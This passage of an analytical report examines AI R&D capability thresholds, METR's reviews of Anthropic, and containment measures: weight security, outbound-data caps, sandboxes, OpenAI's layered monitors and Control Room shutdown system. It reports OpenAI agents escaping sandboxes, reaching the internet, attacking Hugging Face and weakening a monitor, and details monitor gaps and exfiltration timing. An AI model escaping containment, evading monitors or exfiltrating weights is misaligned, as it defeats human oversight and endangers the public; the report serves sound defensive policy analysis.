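The usual reply is that a policy can use leading indicators. OpenAI's Critical level includes one, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which a company could in principle recognise before its pace of progress changed. The word "expect" in Anthropic's threshold serves a similar purpose. It worked as intended in November, when the company declared the threshold met without waiting for a full doubling to appear in its scores.

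But an early determination is harder to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them. A company that can declare a threshold met based on a forecast can also avoid doing so by forecasting less acceleration, and outsiders wouldn't know.

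For containment, it is better to judge early on weak evidence than to wait for good evidence, because a false alarm costs money and slows research for a while, but nobody can get stolen weights back. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. AI R&D-4 was such a threshold, which makes its removal harder to defend.

### Companies that grade themselves

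Under each of these policies, the company decides whether it has crossed the threshold, even though it benefits from continuing. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, but readers had only Anthropic's argument to judge by.

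The August report got a better review. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR believed that the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

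A factor of 1.97 is barely "less than a factor of 2", and even METR's later estimate had a confidence interval far too wide to distinguish the two. When a threshold is sharp and the measurement is this uncertain, the decision depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could show otherwise. If the same rule had applied to this threshold in July, METR's "plausible" would have been enough to trigger stronger security.

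Outsiders disagreed about the later data too. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, wrote in November that from her reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed". Her view may differ from the majority's partly because the study covered several more months and newer models.

In its defense, Anthropic invited METR in, let it publish its disagreement, and soon afterwards made a determination that few investors would find reassuring. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has also had the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These are real improvements on a company checking its own work in private, but they give reviewers no say over the result. Only Anthropic could act on METR's argument that the threshold had plausibly been crossed.

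The plainest statement appeared in a share-offering document. This may matter because shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, but it is hard to sue over a vague system card.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold depends on both the size and the cause of the acceleration. The cause is hard to establish because the company hired people, bought chips and improved its methods during the same months that its staff came to rely on Claude. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

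METR assessed what was driving the acceleration partly by ruling out other causes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it lasted. METR thought that other factors probably contributed more than AI in late 2025, as Lorica notes, but that AI probably contributed more by October 2026.

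The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible, and METR's tentative estimate of 80% easily satisfies that. The comparison with a world without AI help is harder to satisfy. On METR's figures, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace if it had no AI help, so its actual pace, twice the old one, is only about 1.7 times its pace without AI (2 / 1.2). By this calculation, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.4 times its old pace to meet the policy's definition of a doubling.

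This may be why the company relied on expectation. The result also depends heavily on the baseline, which nobody can observe. If the non-AI causes were temporary, the pace without AI would have fallen back to 1 by now, and the same data would meet the threshold.

The attribution problem matters much less for containment, because the danger of theft depends on what the stolen model can do next, not on why Anthropic sped up last year. A test that gives the model to a separate team with its own chips, and measures how much faster that team works, would measure that danger better than arguing over what caused the developer's own progress.

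### Doubts among researchers

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) summarises Field's study with Douglas and Krueger, based on interviews with 25 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three American universities. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would compound, so at least 11 did both.

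The two views are compatible. Eighteen interviewees worried that faster AI research would amplify other dangers, such as biological and cyber attacks, and leave less time to respond to them. A single large jump in the pace would have both effects, even if progress never sped up again.

The sceptics' doubts affect the design of the threshold. Anthropic counts a doubling in pace only if continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. If the sceptics are right, a company could double its pace once, settle at the new speed and never meet that condition. The model behind that doubling would be just as valuable to a thief, so dropping the condition would be better for security.

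Interviewees who doubted that a loop was imminent most often said that AI would first need a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or research taste. Others thought that models would need a better way to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current scaling trends to continue until AI matched human researchers. These opinions are somewhat dated, because Field conducted the interviews over the year before August 2026 and METR published its study of Anthropic in November. The interviewees were also a small group, and researchers who believe in the technology are more likely to work at the companies building it.

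Opinion was split over red lines, the thresholds at which a government should step in. Field writes that a precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain danger less well. Among the company policies, DeepMind's threshold of "substantially accelerating" could cover almost any form the danger took, but nobody could prove a violation. Anthropic's threshold of a doubling is precise enough to test, but it led to an argument over whether 1.97 counted as below 2.

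Of the 20 interviewees who discussed whether companies would release models capable of AI research as public products, only four thought they would, and half expected companies to keep their most capable models to themselves. A company that checks its thresholds only when it prepares a release would miss such models during the months when they do the most research. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework partly addresses this problem by extending its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

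All the interviewees agreed that governments and the public need to see more of what happens inside the companies, and that governments need more expertise of their own. Field recommends that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, run its own benchmark of the length of tasks AI can complete and publish regular forecasts, which would reduce reliance on companies' own ratings. But the benchmark would need many more tasks that take people days or weeks, since METR's estimates became unreliable in 2026 because it had too few.

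## Security, containment and pauses tied to research ability

A capability threshold protects people only if crossing it changes how a company guards and uses its models. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes they had made in recent months. Some make model weights harder to steal or make it harder for agents to escape containment. Both companies have also paused or delayed training to leave more time for this work.

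### Fewer routes to the weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his company's measures on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic now has highly restricted clusters of chips for training and running its most sensitive models. A separate cluster can exclude most of the people, programs and network connections of an ordinary research cluster, any of which a thief might use to get in.

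The number of people with access matters because any one of them could steal the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to someone who does. With 1,000 such people, the chance of at least one theft is almost 10% a year. With 50, it is 0.5%. A state would concentrate on the remaining 50, so the real reduction would be smaller. On a research cluster, the company also has to count the agents that have access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the July attack, the company cut back "standing privileges", the permissions an account holds all the time whether or not it needs them.

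Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was typical of AI-driven searches for flaws across the industry. The number reflects a lot of work, but not how serious the flaws were or how many remain. A second, independent search could give a rough estimate of how many remain. If it found 1,000 flaws and 900 were already among the 18,000, the first search had probably caught about 90%, which would put the original total near 20,000. This works only if the two searches have different blind spots, which two copies of the same model would not.

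The company is also replacing suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps write. This removes the risk that someone tampers with a supplier's code before it reaches Anthropic, but it means a model writes more of the software that protects it.

### Limits on outgoing data

A company can also cap how much data leaves the cluster. This works because model weights are much larger than almost any other data that needs to leave. The table shows how long it would take to move a one-terabyte file of weights.

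| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| None, on a connection of a billion bits a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days |
| 8 gigabytes a day | 125 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2.7 years |

Even the lowest of these limits leaves room for a lot of work. A thousand people can read about 10^8 words in a day, which take up around 0.6 gigabytes as plain text. A research cluster could therefore send out everything its staff had time to read and stay under one gigabyte. A service that answers millions of customers sends out far more, so a very low cap suits a research cluster better than a commercial one.

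A slow transfer gives the company time to notice. If its monitoring had a 2% chance of detecting the theft each day, it would have a 91% chance of detecting it within 120 days.

The stolen file also loses value during the transfer, because the thief can't run the model until the whole file arrives. If the model starts four months ahead of the best open-weight models, a four-month transfer uses up the whole lead. A shorter delay is less useful for a research model, because a thief who can improve the model can extend whatever lead remains. The cap on transfer speed for a research model should therefore be low enough that the transfer takes at least as long as the lead, which may be more than four months if the company has never released the model.

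The cap covers only the connection it measures. It doesn't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building, so it has to be combined with physical security and limits on who can access the machines.

### Methods are too small to cap

A cap on outbound data can't protect algorithmic secrets, since a description of a training method may fill only a few pages. The main protection is to limit how many people and agents see each method. For this reason, Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure environments like the new clusters.

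Tighter secrecy makes outside checks harder. Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators are getting less than that, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide. A company could reduce this conflict by giving a few evaluators full access under the same restrictions as its own researchers. They would then know enough to judge the company's claims, although they might not be able to publish their reasons.

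### Training without live internet

In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that was supposed to fetch software for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. Developers then don't need to police which sites an agent visits during training, but they have to use saved or simulated pages for training tasks that depend on websites.

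OpenAI has also put several barriers around each job so that no single break-in should be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

The extra barriers help less if they can fail together. If three barriers each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently, all three would fail 1 time in 1,000. If there were also a 1 in 100 chance that one shared fault opened all three, the total would rise to about 1.1%, eleven times as high, with almost all of the risk coming from the shared fault. Many jobs depended on the package store that the agents took over in July. OpenAI says it has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services, which probably helps more than adding another barrier of the same kind.

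The company tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. This is a sensible use of models that are good at finding flaws. But a failed attempt shows only that those models didn't find a way out in the time they had, and the next model may be better at finding one.

OpenAI loosens a model's isolation when staff start using it for everyday work. It acknowledges that the risk then rises, because employees can give the model access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. At this stage, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. A model that does research for the company runs under these looser conditions for much of the time it is in use, so the rule against live internet access in training addresses only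 part of the problem.

### Monitoring

OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on the tests that led to the July attack. It has since built a four-stage monitoring system, which it described on 29 October. Small classifiers first read the model's internal activity at every token and flag anything suspicious. A reviewing model then checks the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If it finds cause for concern, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to work out what happened. For sensitive jobs, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

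Each stage costs more than the one before, so most activity goes no further than the classifiers. OpenAI doesn't yet know how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and it sends the reviewing model a random 5% of what they pass as harmless. If an agent left signs of sabotage in 100 separate places and the classifiers missed them all, the reviewer would still have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If there were only one sign, the reviewer would have a 5% chance of seeing it and would still have to recognise it as sabotage.

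For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system covers all reinforcement learning (the training stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards), all evaluations and every setting in which the models use tools. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the job if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses a mistake from the summer, when staff saw an early alert and let the test continue.

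To see whether the system would have helped, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. The monitors sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken another half-hour to decide what to do, they would have had plenty of time to stop the break-in.

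The replay is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident, though. OpenAI built them after studying this attack, so they should catch it. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitors, while agents in a live incident might notice them and behave differently. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened one internal monitoring system during coding work.

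The September breakout is better evidence because it involved an unexpected fault in a live run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, one success doesn't show how often the monitors miss something.

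### Stopping a job

Somebody also has to be able to stop the agents, which is difficult when hundreds of teams run their own research code. In November OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identity number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output for that job. If a person or a monitor has cancelled the job, the model produces nothing more. Any job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that its protections are good enough.

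Control Room doesn't rely on the research code to shut itself down. If it breaks or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models fail until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* adds that OpenAI keeps checking for models started outside the system. That check could catch an unauthorised copy inside the data centre, which would run without Control Room's permission.

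A stop instruction can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that this doesn't include the time to notice a problem or decide what to do. The research program may also keep running, though it gets no more output from the model. With the times from September and the full half-hour for a decision, the whole process would take a little under 50 minutes.

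In 50 minutes, a connection of a billion bits a second could carry more than a third of a one-terabyte file. A connection ten times as fast could carry the entire file before the monitors raised an alert. With a cap of 8 gigabytes a day, less than 0.3 gigabytes would get out in that time. Fast shutdown therefore protects weights much better when a company also limits outgoing data.

### What has outside confirmation

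Most of these claims rest on the companies' own accounts.

| Claim | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke out in July and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and outside investigators studied the agents' transcripts |
| The new monitors would have given more than 30 hours' warning | No published independent validation |
| The monitors caught the September breakout in 15 minutes | OpenAI's account only |
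| Control Room stops output within 35 seconds | No independent performance results, and no figures on how often OpenAI has used it |
| Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Amodei's account only |
| Anthropic delayed its next training run | No outside check of the dates, but its share-offering documents also disclosed a delay |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It adds that the 26 October filing already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

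Outside evaluators could test these safeguards without revealing how they work. They could run harmless practice breakouts on days the company didn't choose, then publish how many the monitors caught and how long staff took to stop them.

### What a delay does to the feedback loop

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

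OpenAI has stopped work twice, both times after a breakout. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. After the September incident it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

A delay in pre-training postpones the next model and any speedup it would have brought to research, but it doesn't stop the research that current models are doing. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Amodei expects this to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If software efficiency doubles every six months, six weeks of research makes a training run about 17% more efficient. Anthropic would then start later but get a somewhat better model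 from the same chips.

So a single pause delays the loop by a few weeks without weakening it. Anthropic's other measure applies to every round. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the model is cleared for internal use.

Capability research continues with the older model during the wait, so the amount of progress lost depends on how much faster the new model would have made the work.

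| Research pace with the new model, compared with the old one | Progress lost in a 14-day wait | Progress lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 60 days |

A waiting period holds back little progress when each new model is only slightly better at research, and more as the self-improvement loop gets stronger. It also sets a minimum length for each round. With a 90-day wait, a company could fit in at most four rounds a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. By Ord's argument about generation times, any minimum rules out runaway improvement, though a single round could still bring a large gain.

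Fourteen days is a short time to find hidden problems in a new model, but it lets staff do some testing before the model starts to influence its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he has said the waiting period may get longer.

None of this protects a model from theft. The weights exist as soon as training ends, and a thief who took them on the first day could use them for research while Anthropic was still waiting. Older models also remain as dangerous as they were. A pause helps with containment only if the company uses it to build better barriers, as both companies say they have been doing.

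### Existing laws

Several laws already deal with internal use to some extent, mainly by requiring companies to assess and report risks.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also protect the weights against outside attackers and insiders, and report serious incidents, including a model copying out its own weights. The security duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, which follows the same logic as the open-weight objection to strict security. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so it is less clear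 how far they cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. The state can fine a company that breaks its own published framework, but the law doesn't set a security level the framework must meet.

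New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble California's law, but the reporting deadlines differ. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and usually 15 days in California. Neither law requires a company to stop using a model for research when it reaches a given level of ability.

Companies can satisfy such laws with documents separate from the policies they use to make decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its models under the EU Act, while its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal limits on training compute. OpenAI says this lets its own policy go beyond the law. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, which thezvi takes as proof that a company will give regulators one document and follow another if necessary.

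### Amodei's proposed speed limit

Amodei complained in June that governments react too slowly to AI. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. His November essay proposes a federal law for frontier AI companies.

Much of the oversight would apply before a model reaches any customer. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or outside testers they license would test the models, and regulators could block internal training and use as well as public release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company under a system similar to bank supervision.

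The proposed limit on self-improvement is a longer version of Anthropic's own rule. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the period. Amodei distinguishes AI that helps with development from AI that builds its successor without people. He thinks current systems can't yet build their successors without people but may be able to soon, and that letting this happen without human oversight would be dangerous.

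"Much more capable" would need a precise definition. If the rule applied only to gains of five points on some index, a company could train a series of models, each four points better than the one before, and never have to wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

Amodei would also block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, but gives no values for the thresholds. For security against theft, a capability threshold is better in principle, because a fixed cap on computing power allows more capable models as algorithms improve.

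### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they argued that even a model designed to follow human intentions might be hard to control if nobody could understand what it was doing. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

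OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on the measure.

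Companies can't easily compare their scores because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 100. Another splits the word in two and gives each half 1 in 10. Both have given the whole word the same probability, but the first scores 100 and the second 10. Measuring per character would solve this, as long as every company used the same text and no model had seen it in training.

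A bigger difficulty is that perplexity misses part of what makes a model good at research. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who first suggested the idea on 22 November, has admitted that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Better agent programs can also make the same model much more useful without changing how well it predicts text. A research threshold based on perplexity would therefore need direct tests of research work as well, and OpenAI allows for this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

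The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company exceeded it. It relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Amodei wants a law instead, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could put everyone at risk. Both approaches would require more safety before allowing more capability, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

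### Rivals, costs and enforcement

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. The most common objection to pacing is that rivals won't slow down. Scientific American reported that Anthropic suggested a global way to coordinate a slowdown and said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

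How long a company can wait without falling behind depends on its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at roughly six to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. If a company trains two new generations a year and each makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 90-day wait for each would set it back by about a month of progress a year. If each generation tripled the pace, the loss would be four months a year, and a six-month lead would last only 18 months against a rival that otherwise kept up. Waiting therefore sets a company back most when its models speed up research most, which is also when letting them do that research unsupervised would be most dangerous. A stolen copy would remove the lead at once, so a country that wants its companies to wait needs them to secure their weights first.

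The largest companies seem able to afford the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the model use it covers. If the total number of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, the AI researchers would have 83% as much computation as they would without monitoring. In the growth model with λ at 0.8, a six-month doubling of software efficiency would then take almost seven months. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the extra cost will squeeze profits and make it harder for new companies to reach the frontier. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced its delay, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

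Enforcement is a more serious problem, especially for rules about how a company uses a model internally. The 14-day rule depends on the difference between capability research and safety research, and Anthropic decides which is which. Many projects are both. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code makes the next model safer and also helps the company train it faster. thezvi raises a similar concern about mandatory risk reports and audits, which a company could treat as a formality unless somebody had the power to reject them.

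A system like Control Room could make a waiting period easier to enforce. Control Room already checks every research job before a model produces output, so it could block jobs without a safety label from using a new model until the wait was over. An embedded evaluator could then examine a sample of the labelled jobs. This would leave records of how the company had classified difficult cases, though it wouldn't settle them.

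Some critics think slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would recognise when to stop. A ban would need some way to find hidden copies of AI models, which theft would make harder.

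Strict containment can also delay safety research. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped many jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and the September halt covered evaluations as well as training. Researchers can't study how a new model behaves if they aren't allowed to run it. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, and Anthropic exempts such work from its waiting period. These exceptions are reasonable, but the exempt jobs still use the newest model, often with access to its own weights or to the tests that will be used on its successor. These jobs need containment at least as strong as the capability research that has to wait.
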